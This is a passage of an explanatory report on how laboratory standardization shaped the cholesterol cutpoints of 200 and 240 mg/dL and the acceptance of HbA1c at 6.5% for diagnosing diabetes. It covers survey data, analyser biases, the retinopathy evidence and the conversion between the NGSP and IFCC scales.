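The sampling ranges follow the guideline's three categories, and the two points on the line are its cutpoints, 200 and 240 mg/dL. A laboratory with a small average bias could still fail if its results were 4% too high at 240 mg/dL. Under the CDC protocol, laboratories should match the reference system "to properly classify patients". In practice, the network allowed a bias of up to 3.3% because its own laboratories also had small biases, half of them within 0.3%.

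Six samples may seem few for this purpose. *Regional interlaboratory standardization of determinations* describes a programme run by laboratories in central Virginia, which calculated that they needed at least 23 samples to have a 90% chance of detecting a 3% bias when results from different laboratories had a CV of 3%. The network partly makes up for its small number of samples by measuring each one six times and averaging the results, which cuts a CV of 3% to about 1.2%. Averaging does not remove errors caused by peculiarities in one patient's blood, because they affect every measurement of it. After the Virginia laboratories recalibrated, all 12 had an average cholesterol bias within 5%, which still did not meet the national goal.

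Work on the national reference system began in 1977, before the cutpoints were set, and the research laboratories behind the population studies had been using the CDC's reference method for even longer. But the program announced the 200 and 240 mg/dL cutpoints before it worked out numerical accuracy goals for ordinary laboratories. The network that tested those laboratories also came after the guideline.

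Few laboratories volunteered for certification. In 1991, 170 applied and 58% passed, and in 1992, 167 applied and 79% passed. By October 1993, about 154,000 laboratories had registered under the new federal rules, although not all of them tested cholesterol. CDC officials replied that the network had certified 95% of the most common types of analyser. This was useful because when a manufacturer corrects its calibration, the correction reaches all its customers. But certification showed only how an analyser could perform when run well, and a badly maintained one could still give wrong results.

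The federal government set a target for 90% of clinical laboratories to meet the accuracy standard by 2000. According to figures in Hoerger and colleagues, 18% of the laboratories that asked for certification that year still had a bias above 3%, even though they were presumably more motivated than most.

### Survey samples that behaved unlike blood

The College of American Pathologists and the CDC sent two samples to 997 laboratories to see how accurately they measured cholesterol in actual patients' samples. One was ordinary fresh-frozen serum, and the other was the freeze-dried material that the College normally used in its surveys. Ross and colleagues published the results in 1993, and GAO reports them in detail. The 900 results on the fresh-frozen serum had an average bias of only 0.1% and a coefficient of variation (CV) of 4.6%.

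The average was so good because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Ross and colleagues sorted the laboratories into 37 groups by analyser and reagent, and 26 groups had a statistically significant bias. GAO quotes them as saying that 13 methods, or 41%, exceeded the 3% limit, but 13 out of 37 is 35%. In GAO's list of biases, 13 groups are above 3.0% and 15 are at or above 3.0%. Since 15 out of 37 is 41%, the quotation probably mixes the two counts.

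The average bias in the list, weighted by the number of laboratories using each method, is 0.1%, the same as the published figure. The average is 2.3% if plus and minus signs are ignored. About 31% of the laboratories on the list used a method with a bias of more than 3%.

These differences could change a patient's classification. The two most common systems in the list, used by 52 and 51 laboratories, read 3.2% low and 1.8% high, respectively. A patient with a reference value of 205 mg/dL would get 198 ("desirable") from the first and 209 ("borderline high") from the second.

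The freeze-dried samples introduced an error of their own, because processing changes the fluid around the cholesterol (the matrix) and some analysers then misread the sample even though they measure fresh blood correctly. Naito and colleagues (1993) found this *matrix effect* when they compared fresh serum with the College's survey material in 112 Veterans Affairs (VA) hospital laboratories. Six of the eight main instrument groups had significant errors that appeared only with the survey material. One make of analyser read it 8.9% too low on average, and another 4.4% too high.

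Because of matrix effects, a laboratory with the first of those analysers would come close to failing the federal survey, which allowed an error of 10%, even though its patients' results were accurate. If its staff adjusted the analyser to correct the survey result, they would start reporting patients' cholesterol almost 10% too high. Matrix effects also cast doubt on the figures for 1949 to 1990, because some of the variation in those surveys may have come from the samples rather than the laboratories.

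After Ross and colleagues corrected for matrix effects, 92 to 93% of results met the 8.9% goal. The surveyed laboratories were close, since the figure would have been at least 95% if every laboratory had met the goal. But the study excluded laboratories with incomplete data or very erratic results, and most participants were hospitals. The VA laboratories, which belonged to a standardization programme run with the CDC, did less well on bias alone. About 87% were within 5% of the reference method, and 63% were within 3%.

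### Small analysers in doctors' offices and shopping malls

The "know your cholesterol number" campaign led many Americans to get tested at health fairs, workplaces and shopping malls, where staff often used a desk-top analyser to test a drop of blood from a finger. The program's accuracy goals were the same for these devices as for large analysers. GAO identified 13 recent evaluations of desk-top analysers and gave most space to those by Kaufman and colleagues (1990) and Miller and colleagues (1993). Each compared five analysers, three of which were in both studies.

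| Analyser | Bias at 200 and 240 mg/dL (Kaufman) | Misclassified (Kaufman) | Bias on finger-prick blood (Miller) | Classified too high / too low on finger-prick blood (Miller) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ektachem DT-60 | 1.4 to 1.6% | 5% | 2.6% | 7% / 4% |
| Vision | 0.8 to 1.3% | 6% | 8.4% | 18% / 0% |
| Reflotron | 5.2 to 6.3% | 17% | 4.1% | 14% / 2% |
| Seralyzer | 9.7 to 9.8% | 25% | – | – |
| Analyst | 9.7 to 10.4% | 26% | – | – |
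| QuickRead | – | – | 18.4% | 38% / 0% |
| Liposcan | – | – | not given | 3% / 37% |

Kaufman and colleagues tested the devices under tightly controlled conditions, so the devices probably performed better than they would in routine use. The best two classified about 95% of samples correctly, which was as good as a large laboratory could expect. The Reflotron's main problem was scatter, with a CV of 13.3%, more than four times the goal.

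The Vision did much worse when Miller and colleagues tested it, and the type of blood explains part of the difference. It read 8.4% high on blood from a finger but 4.0% high on blood from a vein, and its rate of falsely high classifications fell from 18% to 6%. The type of sample mattered even more for the QuickRead, which read whole blood from a vein 16.5% high but had a bias of 1.8% on plasma, the liquid left after the blood cells are removed. A manufacturer could therefore show excellent results on plasma for a device that needlessly sent a third of people at a health fair to the doctor. Miller and colleagues concluded that none of the five analysers met the program's goals for bias and precision.

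A home kit called the AccuMeter had also just gone on sale. On average its results were within the 3% limit for bias, but individual readings were too high or too low by an average of more than 5%, and 18 to 20% of samples fell outside the 8.9% goal. About one kit in twenty gave no reading. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed the kit onto the market even though it did not meet the program's goals, which did not legally restrict what manufacturers could sell. Officials told GAO that the law required only "substantial equivalence" to a device already on sale.

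### The health department's reply

In its comments on a draft of GAO's report, the Department of Health and Human Services said that cholesterol measurement had improved substantially and that accuracy across the country was better than the report suggested. It agreed that laboratories needed better survey materials, free of matrix effects, but rejected a recommendation that it assess how many patients the tests misclassified, because it considered the existing information sufficient. GAO dropped the recommendation, noting that NIH and the CDC had relevant work under way.

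The department had a good case that hospital laboratories were ready, since the study by Ross and colleagues had found their results close to the goal. But hospitals made up only 6% of registered laboratories, while doctors' offices made up 59%. Inspectors had begun visiting laboratories in September 1992 and had found major deficiencies in 500 of the first 6,200 visits, but GAO did not say what they were. GAO could find no national figures on how many laboratories tested cholesterol or how well they did it, and neither it nor the department could show how accurate the average American's cholesterol test was.

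Later surveys support the department's optimism that agreement was improving. From 2000 to 2006 the College used samples that were relatively free of matrix effects, and the CDC checked their values. Hoerger and colleagues put the average size of the bias at 1.2% in 2000 and 0.7% in 2006. Seven of 25 methods were more than 3% off in 2003, but only one of 21 was in 2006. In a special accuracy survey in 2009, between 98.6% and 100% of laboratories came within 10% of the target for total cholesterol. Laboratories chose to join that survey, though, and a 10% limit is too loose to detect the biases that move people across a cutpoint.

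### Could doctors have used the cutpoints without standardization?

The cutpoints seem to have been usable with laboratories as they were in 1987, even though the goals came later and many laboratories missed them. Hoerger and colleagues modelled how many people the biases in the surveys would put in the wrong category at 200 and 240 mg/dL. For men the share was about 14% in 1985 and 5% in 2009, and for women it was almost the same. Their model includes bias but not scatter, and the errors it produces are all between neighbouring categories.

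Those percentages are rough. The samples in both years were prone to matrix effects, which could make the biases look larger than they were for patients. But the researchers had to measure bias against the average of all methods, which hides any error the methods shared. With the better samples of 2000 and 2006, the shares for men were 3.9% and 2.3%.

The guideline's repeat tests and LDL measurement gave doctors some protection from a single bad result. They gave less protection from a laboratory's bias, because the same laboratory would often run them and would usually calculate LDL from its own measurement of total cholesterol.

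With the variation between laboratories seen in 1949 or 1969, the cutpoints would have been useless to doctors because they would have given most borderline patients the wrong label. They would have become workable between 1969 and 1983, well before the program set its accuracy goals. They then grew more reliable gradually as agreement improved, with no single point at which they went from useless to sound.

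Standardization was essential earlier, when researchers were collecting the evidence for the cutpoints. They could combine results from different cities and decades only because their laboratories measured on the CDC's scale. Otherwise, the risk found at 240 mg/dL in one study might have appeared at 220 or 260 in another, and no committee could have chosen a sensible number. The protocol for certifying laboratories specifies blood serum from a vein because the population studies had used it.

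The benefit of the later work is much harder to measure. Hoerger and colleagues estimated that the CDC's standardization programmes, which cost $1.7 million a year, produced benefits worth between $338 million and $7.6 billion a year by reducing deaths from heart disease. They reached the higher figure by crediting the programmes with 5% of the gains from lower cholesterol, the median guess of four experts whose answers ranged from 2 or 3% to more than 50%. The CDC helped to fund the study, after NIH's heart institute stopped paying for one of the programmes in 2008. The conclusion that the benefits exceed the costs is still fairly robust, because it would hold even if the programmes were responsible for only 0.01% of those gains. The researchers thought that laboratory results would probably become less accurate if the programmes closed, though not as inaccurate as in 1980.

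### The same goals after thirty years

Under the March 2026 guideline, American doctors treat mainly by estimated risk and LDL goals, but laboratory reports still use the 200 mg/dL limit for total cholesterol. Cao and colleagues recommend that reports print it as the single threshold for a desirable level. About half of American adults are above it.

Errors in total cholesterol still affect patients' LDL results, because most laboratories calculate LDL by subtracting HDL and one-fifth of the triglycerides, another type of fat in the blood, from total cholesterol. With a total of 240, an HDL of 50 and triglycerides of 150, the formula gives 240 − 50 − 30 = 160 mg/dL. If the laboratory measures the total 3% too high but the other two correctly, it reports a total of 247 and calculates an LDL of 167, which is 4.5% too high. A total cholesterol test that just meets its 3% goal for bias can therefore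 produce an LDL error above the 4% limit for LDL. Cao and colleagues recommend newer formulas that are more accurate when triglycerides are high, but these also start from total cholesterol.

The goals of 3% for bias and 3% for CV have not changed since the early 1990s, although the technology has improved. *Reducing Lipid Panel Error Allowances to Improve the Accuracy of Cardiovascular Risk* (*Clinical Chemistry*, 2023) tests whether those goals are still good enough. The researchers used cholesterol and related results to sort 8,506 people from a national health survey into the four risk groups of the 2018 American guideline. They then added as much bias and scatter to the results as the goals allow, along with normal biological variation, and sorted everyone again. Up to 10% of people moved to a different group, which the researchers called unacceptable.

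That is somewhat below the 13% in the CAP table, which covers laboratory error alone at the 200 and 240 cutpoints. The rate is probably lower because the risk groups also depend on factors like age and blood pressure, so an error in cholesterol is less likely to change a person's group. Tightening the goals would help only a little. When the researchers reduced the allowed bias by 1% and held the CV to 3% for every test in the panel, misclassification fell by up to 10%, presumably from about 10 people in 100 to 9. Averaging samples taken at different times reduced the effect of biological variation.

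The 10% describes laboratories that only just meet the goals, and most do better. A bias of 0.7%, the average in the 2006 survey, would move the 240 mg/dL cutpoint by less than 2 mg/dL. A laboratory with a steady bias of 2.9% would move it by about 7 mg/dL and could still earn a certificate.

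## Why was HbA1c rejected for diagnosing diabetes in 1997 and accepted in 2009?

American experts rejected HbA1c for diagnosis in 1997 mainly because laboratories' results disagreed and because the test missed many people whom glucose tests would have diagnosed. By 2009 laboratories' results agreed much better, and an international committee recommended a diagnostic cutpoint of 6.5%. HbA1c still missed many of those people, but the committee did not think this ruled it out.

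### The refusals of 1997 and 2003

The American committee that lowered the fasting glucose cutpoint in 1997 also considered HbA1c. In its data from Egypt, the Pima Indians and an American national survey, diabetic eye disease rose with HbA1c much as it rose with glucose. The committee still advised against using HbA1c for diagnosis, "in part because of the lack of assay standardization", as the International Expert Committee later put it. In *A New Look at Screening and Diagnosing Diabetes Mellitus* (2008), Saudek, Herman and colleagues write that experts at the time considered the test "inadequately standardized and insensitive". Poor standardization was a major reason but not the only one, and neither account ranks the objections.

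Poor standardization also made it hard to choose a cutpoint. In the committee's data, eye disease began to increase at an HbA1c somewhere between 6.0 and 7.0%. Without a common scale, nobody could tell how much of that range reflected real differences between populations and how much came from differences between assays.

The committee reconsidered the question in 2003. It accepted that a national programme had by then standardized the vast majority of American assays, but it still saw "disadvantages" in using HbA1c for diagnosis. Paxton (2010), in *A1c*, a feature in the magazine of the College of American Pathologists (CAP), quotes the committee's conclusion that adding the test was "still premature". The World Health Organization and the International Diabetes Federation also declined to adopt the test after a 2005 meeting, because they thought the problems with measurement accuracy outweighed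 its convenience.

Many doctors were using HbA1c to diagnose diabetes anyway. In a 2005 survey of 258 physicians at a medical conference, 58% said they did. They had no official cutpoint, so two doctors could classify the same result differently. David Sacks, who ran clinical chemistry at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, told Paxton that colleagues there "sort of shrugged their shoulders" when asked which cutoffs they used.

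### How much laboratories disagreed

In the early 1990s, laboratories measured different components of glycated haemoglobin. Some measured HbA1c, some HbA1 (a broader fraction that includes HbA1c), and others all haemoglobin with glucose attached. These quantities have different values in the same blood, so two laboratories could both measure accurately and report different numbers. *Interlaboratory comparison of glycohemoglobin results* (Naito, Goldstein and colleagues, 1991) describes how CAP reorganized its survey to group results by the component each laboratory measured.

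Randie Little, who coordinates the American standardization network, has described HbA1c measurement in 1993 as "chaos". The American Diabetes Association nevertheless began recommending HbA1c treatment targets in 1994. *Status of Hemoglobin A1c Measurement and Goals for Improvement* (Little, Rohlfing and Sacks, 2011) reports that doctors struggled to use those targets because results from different assays were not comparable.

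CAP graded each laboratory against others using the same method, so if the whole group read too high, every member could still pass. Sacks told Paxton that such a method could report a true HbA1c of 7% as 8%, an error of about 14%.

The National Glycohemoglobin Standardization Program (NGSP), which began in 1996, aligned the different methods with the assay used in the Diabetes Control and Complications Trial, a large study that had linked lower HbA1c to fewer complications. A reported 7% would then mean the same as 7% in the trial. Manufacturers earned certification by showing that their results were close to the program's. From September 2007, the 95% range of the differences had to lie within 0.85 percentage points, which still allowed a certified method to report some samples at 6.5% as 7.3%. CAP added pressure when it began grading laboratories against values assigned by the NGSP. It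 narrowed its limit from 15% at first to 8% in 2010 and 7% in 2011, which reduced the acceptable range for a sample at 6.5% from 5.5–7.5% to about 6.0–7.0%. Some manufacturers dropped methods that they could not bring within the 8% limit.

By 2008, more than 99% of American laboratories that measured HbA1c used certified methods. At a March 2011 meeting of the federal Diabetes Mellitus Interagency Coordinating Committee, Little reported that more than 90% of laboratories passed CAP's survey at the 7% limit.

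British results were less reassuring, although Britain had been harmonizing its methods for more than a decade. *HbA1c for diabetes diagnosis*, Eric Kilpatrick's critique of the new proposals, reports a June 2009 survey in which 251 laboratories measured HbA1c at around 6.5%. Results within two standard deviations of the average ranged from 5.8 to 7.2%, which implies a CV between laboratories of about 5.4%. If the results followed a bell curve, about 80% of the laboratories would have met the American 7% limit, and a patient with a true value of 6.3% would have had a 28% chance of a diabetes result from a laboratory chosen at random.

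### The decisions from 2007 to 2011

In 2007, diabetes organizations and the International Federation of Clinical Chemistry (IFCC) issued a consensus statement on standardizing HbA1c measurement worldwide. It set no diagnostic cutpoint. This statement and a second one in 2010 made the IFCC's reference system the only recognized basis for standardizing HbA1c, according to *Clinical application guidelines for blood glucose monitoring in China (2022 edition)* (2022). Kilpatrick compares the change to setting wristwatches by an atomic clock instead of Big Ben, which provides a better reference but doesn't make the watches keep better time.

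In 2008, Saudek and colleagues proposed 6.5% as a diagnostic cutpoint. Metrika, which made a small HbA1c test, funded their panel's meeting, but the six specialists said they deliberated independently of the company. They argued that HbA1c was now well standardized and that the existing rules delayed diagnosis. About 30% of Americans with diabetes didn't know they had it. In one study they cited, 95% of the blood tests doctors used for opportunistic screening were random glucose tests, the least sensitive kind.

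The International Expert Committee also chose 6.5% in 2009, but it wanted HbA1c to become the usual test for diabetes, with glucose tests used only when HbA1c was unavailable or unsuitable. The American Diabetes Association adopted the cutpoint in January 2010 but kept the glucose criteria as equal alternatives. Richard Bergenstal, the association's president of medicine and science, told Paxton that doctors in countries without good HbA1c testing feared being treated as "second-class citizens" if they relied on fasting glucose.

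Bergenstal called standardization the major change that had made HbA1c acceptable for diagnosis. *Hemoglobin A1c measurement for the diagnosis of Type 2 diabetes in children*, a commentary from the Pediatric Endocrine Society, attributes the 2010 decision to standardization and to HbA1c's link to eye disease. The Food and Drug Administration had still not approved HbA1c tests for diagnosis, only for monitoring.

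The World Health Organization also accepted HbA1c for diagnosis in 2011. It rated the evidence "moderate" and its recommendation "conditional", and left each country to decide whether the test suited its circumstances. It advised governments to make accurate glucose testing generally available in primary care before introducing HbA1c for diagnosis.

These decisions had different conditions attached:

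| Decision | Assay requirement | Confirmation in a patient without symptoms | Small point-of-care devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide consensus, 2007 | Calibration to the IFCC reference system | Not covered | Not covered |
| Saudek and colleagues, 2008 | Standardized method, suited to haemoglobin variants common locally | Glucose test if HbA1c is 6.5–6.9%; either test if it is 7.0% or more | Possible where laboratories are hard to reach |
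| International Expert Committee, 2009 | Standardized laboratory method | Second HbA1c test | Not accepted for diagnosis |
| American Diabetes Association, 2010 | NGSP-certified laboratory method | Repeat test on another day | Not accepted for diagnosis |
| World Health Organization, 2011 | Low CV, calibration to IFCC standards, strict quality assurance | Second HbA1c or glucose result in the diabetes range | Avoid single-use kits unless nothing else is available or quality assurance is strict |

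The 2008 proposal gave the best protection against laboratory bias, although it was mainly meant to guard against medical conditions that distort HbA1c. A fasting glucose test doesn't share the HbA1c assay's bias, so it can expose a false result near the cutpoint, which a second HbA1c test in the same laboratory usually can't do. The International Expert Committee advised against mixing methods because HbA1c and glucose often disagree and could confuse doctors, but its rule removed the independent check that a glucose test provides.

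Experts objected to point-of-care devices partly because clinics using them were exempt from proficiency testing, so errors could go unnoticed. Sacks told the federal committee that some devices failed to meet accuracy criteria. Even a device that was accurate when it left the factory could later drift or be used incorrectly.

The agreement between these bodies is weaker evidence than it looks, because some people took part in more than one of the decisions. Bergenstal convened the 2008 panel, and Sacks was a member of it. David Nathan of Harvard was the 2009 report's corresponding author and an outside expert for the World Health Organization.

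### Advantages that did not depend on standardization

The committees had several other reasons to prefer HbA1c. Patients don't have to fast, so a doctor can test them at an afternoon appointment. A refrigerated HbA1c sample also keeps for at least a week, whereas glucose in a tube of blood can fall by 3 to 10 mg/dL within one to four hours at room temperature, even with a preservative. A person with a fasting glucose of 130 mg/dL could therefore test below the 126 cutpoint because of a delay in the laboratory.

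HbA1c also has the modest advantage of varying less from day to day than fasting glucose, though sources differ on how much less. The International Expert Committee put this variation at 2% for HbA1c and 12 to 15% for fasting glucose. Kilpatrick, Bloomgarden and Zimmet (2009), in *Is haemoglobin A1c a step forward for diagnosing diabetes?*, cited a study that found 3.6% and 5.7%. In national survey data presented to the federal committee, 80% of people with an HbA1c in the diabetes range were still in it when retested, compared with 70% for fasting glucose.

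Most of these arguments could have been made in 1997. Fasting was just as inconvenient then, and the 1997 committee's report had already shown the link between HbA1c and eye disease. The evidence on complications later became stronger, with a pooled analysis of about 28,000 people from nine countries. The other major change was that laboratories' HbA1c results agreed more closely, which answered an objection the earlier committees had made.

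The experts also became more sceptical of glucose testing, the existing method that HbA1c only had to match. In 2009 they argued that HbA1c assays were at least as accurate and precise as glucose assays, many of which had a significant bias.

Some experts disputed that comparison. Lawrence Phillips told the federal committee in 2011 that glucose results varied by only 2 to 3% between laboratories and that HbA1c varied much more. In a later simulation, Chai and colleagues used wider ranges of bias for glucose than for HbA1c, which supports the 2009 committee. However, the smaller HbA1c biases still misclassified about as many people as the glucose biases did.

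### Critics and the replies to them

Kilpatrick, a consultant in chemical pathology at Hull, accepted that better standardization had weakened one of the main objections to HbA1c, but his survey figures showed that the objection remained. Most of his other criticisms would have applied even if every laboratory had reported identical values.

Some criticisms concerned patients whose HbA1c is misleading. Iron deficiency can raise it by 1 to 1.5 percentage points, enough to move a healthy person into the diabetes range. Haemoglobin variants distort the results of some analysers but not others. Doctors had usually spotted such cases because the HbA1c didn't fit the patient's glucose, and Kilpatrick asked how they would notice if they stopped measuring glucose. The committees recommended glucose tests for patients with a condition known to distort HbA1c, but that helps only if the doctor knows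 the patient has it.

Kilpatrick also objected to the cutpoint, noting that 50 to 60% of people whose fasting glucose was in the diabetes range had an HbA1c below 6.5%. He asked whether someone with an HbA1c of 6.4% and a fasting glucose of 10 mmol/L (180 mg/dL), far above the glucose cutpoint, had diabetes. Nathan explained that the committee had deliberately preferred to miss some cases rather than diagnose too many people. The American Diabetes Association and the World Health Organization gave a more practical answer by keeping the glucose criteria, so an HbA1c of 6.4% does not rule out diabetes in a person whose glucose tests are abnormal.

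This compromise removed the critics' main objection, which was to using HbA1c alone. Paul Zimmet, one of Kilpatrick's co-authors, was one of the World Health Organization's experts, who all agreed to its recommendation. Kilpatrick joined the British group that produced *Use of HbA1c in the diagnosis of diabetes* (John, Hillson and Alberti, 2011). The group judged that laboratories in the national quality schemes met the World Health Organization's conditions, and it told doctors to repeat a patient's test in the same laboratory within two weeks. Using the same laboratory avoids mistaking a difference between laboratories for a change in the patient, but any bias in the first result remains in the second.

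The US Department of Veterans Affairs was more cautious. Its 2010 guidelines required either two results of at least 7%, both from standardized laboratory methods, or one of at least 6.5% with a fasting glucose in the diabetes range. Leonard Pogach, who directed its diabetes programme, said the major reason was variation in HbA1c results, along with racial differences in HbA1c. The rule is close to the 2008 proposal, and its higher cutpoint protects substantially against bias. A laboratory's results would have to be nearly 8% too high for a patient just below 6.5% to average 7.0%, and a laboratory with that much bias would usually fail CAP's 7% limit for error.

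Staff at the federal agency that runs Medicare also had doubts. Elizabeth Koller of the agency told the 2011 meeting that they saw too little evidence for a specific cutpoint and too little precision even at the best laboratories.

### Was standardization necessary or sufficient?

In practice, HbA1c could not become an official diagnostic test until its measurement was standardized. The expert bodies had cited the lack of standardization as a reason for rejecting the test, and the World Health Organization made standardization a condition of approval. A single international cutpoint also makes little sense if laboratories measure different components of haemoglobin.

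Close agreement is not a general requirement for diagnostic tests, however. Doctors had diagnosed diabetes by measuring glucose for decades, despite biased instruments and samples that deteriorated in the tube. Expert committees held HbA1c to a stricter standard because glucose was already in use, and a new test had to be good enough to justify changing the rules.

Standardization was not sufficient for HbA1c to be accepted either. The 2003 refusal is some evidence of this, since most American assays were already standardized, but it isn't conclusive because the criteria for certification and surveys became stricter afterwards. *Effects of Age and Sex in the Diagnosis of Type 2 Diabetes* describes a similar delay in Japan, where the Japan Diabetes Society began work on national standardization in the early 1990s. Better agreement allowed the society to accept a high HbA1c in 1999 as support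 for a diagnosis when a patient had a single high glucose reading, but it did not propose HbA1c as a full criterion until 2010.

The old objection that HbA1c was insensitive also remained. *The Role of Hemoglobin A1C in Diabetes Screening and Diabetic Retinopathy* compared HbA1c with the glucose tests in 10,416 American adults surveyed between 2005 and 2016. An HbA1c of 6.5% or more identified only 26% of those who had undiagnosed diabetes by either fasting glucose or the glucose tolerance test. The comparison takes the glucose results as correct, although the two glucose tests often disagree with each other, so it does not prove that HbA1c is the worse test. Even perfect agreement between laboratories would hardly change the result. To accept HbA1c, the committees had to decide that a convenient test was worth having even if it found fewer cases.

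### The current American rule

The American criterion is still an HbA1c of 6.5% or more, measured by an NGSP-certified method traceable to the assay used in the Diabetes Control and Complications Trial. A diagnosis usually requires two abnormal results, which can now come from different tests. A doctor can therefore confirm a high HbA1c independently with a fasting glucose test, which the 2009 committee had discouraged.

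The American Diabetes Association no longer rules out point-of-care devices, as long as they are approved for diagnosis and certified laboratories run them. But Sacks, Kirkman and Little (2024), in *Point of Care HbA1c in Clinical Practice*, still advise against using the devices to diagnose diabetes because of concerns about accuracy and a lack of data.

### Two orders of events

The HbA1c standardization program began in 1996, and the International Expert Committee recommended a diagnostic cutpoint in 2009. The order was reversed for cholesterol, which had cutpoints in 1987 and accuracy goals only later.

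Cholesterol laboratories were in a better position when their cutpoints came out than HbA1c laboratories were in the early 1990s. The cholesterol laboratories were all trying to measure the same substance, and the studies behind the cutpoints already shared a reference method. Cholesterol results varied between laboratories by 6.2% in 1986, not much worse than the 5.4% implied by the British HbA1c survey of 2009. HbA1c was therefore accepted when its laboratories agreed only slightly better, in percentage terms, than cholesterol laboratories had in 1986, but the same percentage error does more harm with HbA1c.

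Waiting was also more reasonable for HbA1c than for cholesterol, for two reasons. Doctors could use glucose to diagnose diabetes while HbA1c assays improved, but they had no established substitute for measuring cholesterol. And a high total cholesterol led first to further tests and advice on diet, whereas two high HbA1c results would give a patient the diagnosis of a lifelong disease.

Waiting still had a drawback, because many people with diabetes remained undiagnosed and doctors often didn't order fasting tests. It is hard to say how many of those people an earlier HbA1c cutpoint would have helped. With the unstandardized assays of 1997, it would have found some of them sooner but also falsely diagnosed some people who didn't have diabetes, and both numbers would have depended on which laboratories doctors used.

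The American Diabetes Association introduced treatment targets for HbA1c in 1994, two years before the standardization program began. Those targets were easier to justify than a diagnostic cutpoint because, even when results differed between laboratories, a doctor who used the same laboratory each time could see whether a patient's HbA1c was rising or falling. The targets also gave laboratories a practical reason to make their results agree, as the 200 and 240 mg/dL cutpoints had done for cholesterol.

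## Where does 6.5% come from, and on which measurement scale does it hold?

The 6.5% cutpoint comes from studies that compared people's HbA1c with photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Years of high blood glucose damage the retina's small blood vessels, and this damage, called *retinopathy*, is the complication most specific to diabetes. The studies found that moderate retinopathy became more common at around 6.5% on the NGSP scale. The same blood sample has a different value on another scale, so the cutpoint has to change too.

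### The retinopathy evidence

Most of the evidence comes from the DETECT-2 project. *Glycemic thresholds for diabetes-specific retinopathy* (Colagiuri, Lee and colleagues, 2011) pooled data from nine studies, covering 44,623 people aged 20 to 79, of whom 28,010 had an HbA1c result. Four of the studies were American, two were Australian, and India, Japan and Singapore contributed one each. The International Expert Committee, which saw the data before publication, had described them as coming from nine countries, but the published paper's studies came from five.

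The researchers counted only moderate or worse retinopathy, because high blood pressure and other conditions can also cause minor changes in the retina. They split the participants into 20 equal groups by HbA1c and found that retinopathy began to increase between 6.3 and 6.7%. They also tested possible cutpoints for *sensitivity*, the share of people with retinopathy who are at or above the cutpoint, and *specificity*, the share of people without it who are below the cutpoint. The best cutpoint by this method was 6.4%.

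Retinopathy was rare below an HbA1c of 6.0% and became gradually more common above it. The International Expert Committee reported that moderate retinopathy was "virtually nonexistent" among the roughly 20,000 people below 6.5%. But it had looked for the start of the rise in steps of half a percentage point, which are too wide to separate 6.5% from 6.3%. The best cutpoint also differed between versions of the dataset. It was 6.5% in the committee's version, 6.3% in the one the World Health Organization used, and 6.4% in the published paper. The data support a cutpoint near 6.5%, and 6.5% is a convenient number in that range.

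A 3% laboratory bias moves the effective cutpoint to 6.31% or 6.70%, almost exactly the two ends of the DETECT-2 range. The retinopathy data could also justify either of these cutpoints, so the harm comes from disagreement between laboratories.

Individual studies agree much less than the pooled analysis suggests. The World Health Organization listed cutpoints for retinopathy ranging from 5.7% to 7.6%. One study of the Pima Indians gave 5.7%, 6.1% or 7.0%, depending on the method of analysis. That study appeared in 1994, before the NGSP existed, so some of the spread between studies may come from differences in laboratory measurement.

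Asian studies show that the method matters a lot even with more recent measurements. *The Association of Retinopathy and Plasma Glucose and HbA1c*, a study of 3,124 Chinese adults, found that retinopathy rose sharply above 6.4%, but the cutpoint with the best balance of sensitivity and specificity was 5.9%. In *Thresholds of various glycemic measures for diagnosing diabetes*, a study of 2,681 Japanese adults, retinopathy began to rise steeply at about 5.9 to 6.2%, but only 52 participants had it. *Cutoff Point of HbA1c for Diagnosis of Diabetes Mellitus in Chinese Individuals* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2016), a study of 8,391 people, found that 6.5% worked well, with a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 87%.

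*Diagnosing type 2 diabetes using Hemoglobin A1c* (Butler, English and colleagues, 2020), the largest later review, supports 6.5%. It pooled 22 publications on retinopathy. The average prevalence of retinopathy was 3.4% in people with an HbA1c below 6.0%, 2.4% in those from 6.0 to 6.4%, and 8.0% in those at 6.5% or above. Eric Kilpatrick, who had criticized the proposed cutpoint in 2009, was a co-author.

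The review also breaks the results down more finely, showing a jump in prevalence from 0.2% at an HbA1c of 6.3–6.4% to 8.3% at 6.5%. That jump is probably exaggerated. Only four sets of results cover 6.3–6.4%, and the figure for 6.5% probably includes people well above it, because many studies reported everyone from 6.5% upwards as one group. Several studies also counted a single microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel, as retinopathy. This may explain why people with the lowest HbA1c appeared to have more retinopathy than those at 6.0–6.4%. Butler and colleagues note that an earlier review, from 2013, found no consistent threshold.

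Most people above the cutpoint have no retinopathy. In the World Health Organization's version of the DETECT-2 data, sensitivity and specificity were both 86%. If 20 people in every 1,000 have retinopathy, about the same share as in the Japanese study, about 17 of them would be above the cutpoint, along with about 137 people without retinopathy. A high HbA1c is a poor test for existing eye disease. Its use in diagnosis rests on the idea that eye damage becomes more likely from around the cutpoint.

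There is less evidence about future damage, because most studies measured HbA1c and photographed the eyes at about the same time. The World Health Organization found only one follow-up study, from France, that gave a cutpoint. In that study, only 16% of the people who had retinopathy ten years later had started with an HbA1c of 6.0% or more.

### The same blood on different scales

The retinopathy data determined the cutpoint, but the measurement scale comes from two treatment trials. The NGSP matches laboratories' results to those of the Diabetes Control and Complications Trial and the United Kingdom Prospective Diabetes Study.

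*Estimation of the hemoglobin glycation rate constant* explains that the trial method measured some other substances in the blood along with true HbA1c, because the instruments of the time could not separate them. Newer instruments can, but laboratories adjust their results back to the old scale to keep them consistent.

The IFCC's reference system uses a stricter definition. It counts only haemoglobin with glucose attached at one particular site, and expresses the result in millimoles per mole of haemoglobin (mmol/mol). NGSP's *International Federation of Clinical Chemistry (IFCC) Standardization of HbA1c* gives an equation linking the two scales, which rounds to

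NGSP (%) = 0.0915 × IFCC (mmol/mol) + 2.15

For the diabetes cutpoint, this gives

IFCC = (6.5 − 2.15) ÷ 0.0915 = 47.5, or about 48 mmol/mol

A value of 47.5 mmol/mol means that true HbA1c makes up 4.75% of the haemoglobin. A doctor who applied 6.5% to that stricter percentage would not diagnose diabetes until a patient reached 65 mmol/mol, or 8.1% on the NGSP scale. Reporting the stricter measure in mmol/mol makes this mistake less likely, because a cutoff of 48 is hard to confuse with one of 6.5.

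Rounding still causes a small mismatch between the two units. A result of 47 mmol/mol is below the cutpoint of 48, but it converts to 6.45%, which a laboratory would report as 6.5%, so the same patient could meet the cutpoint in percent but not in mmol/mol.

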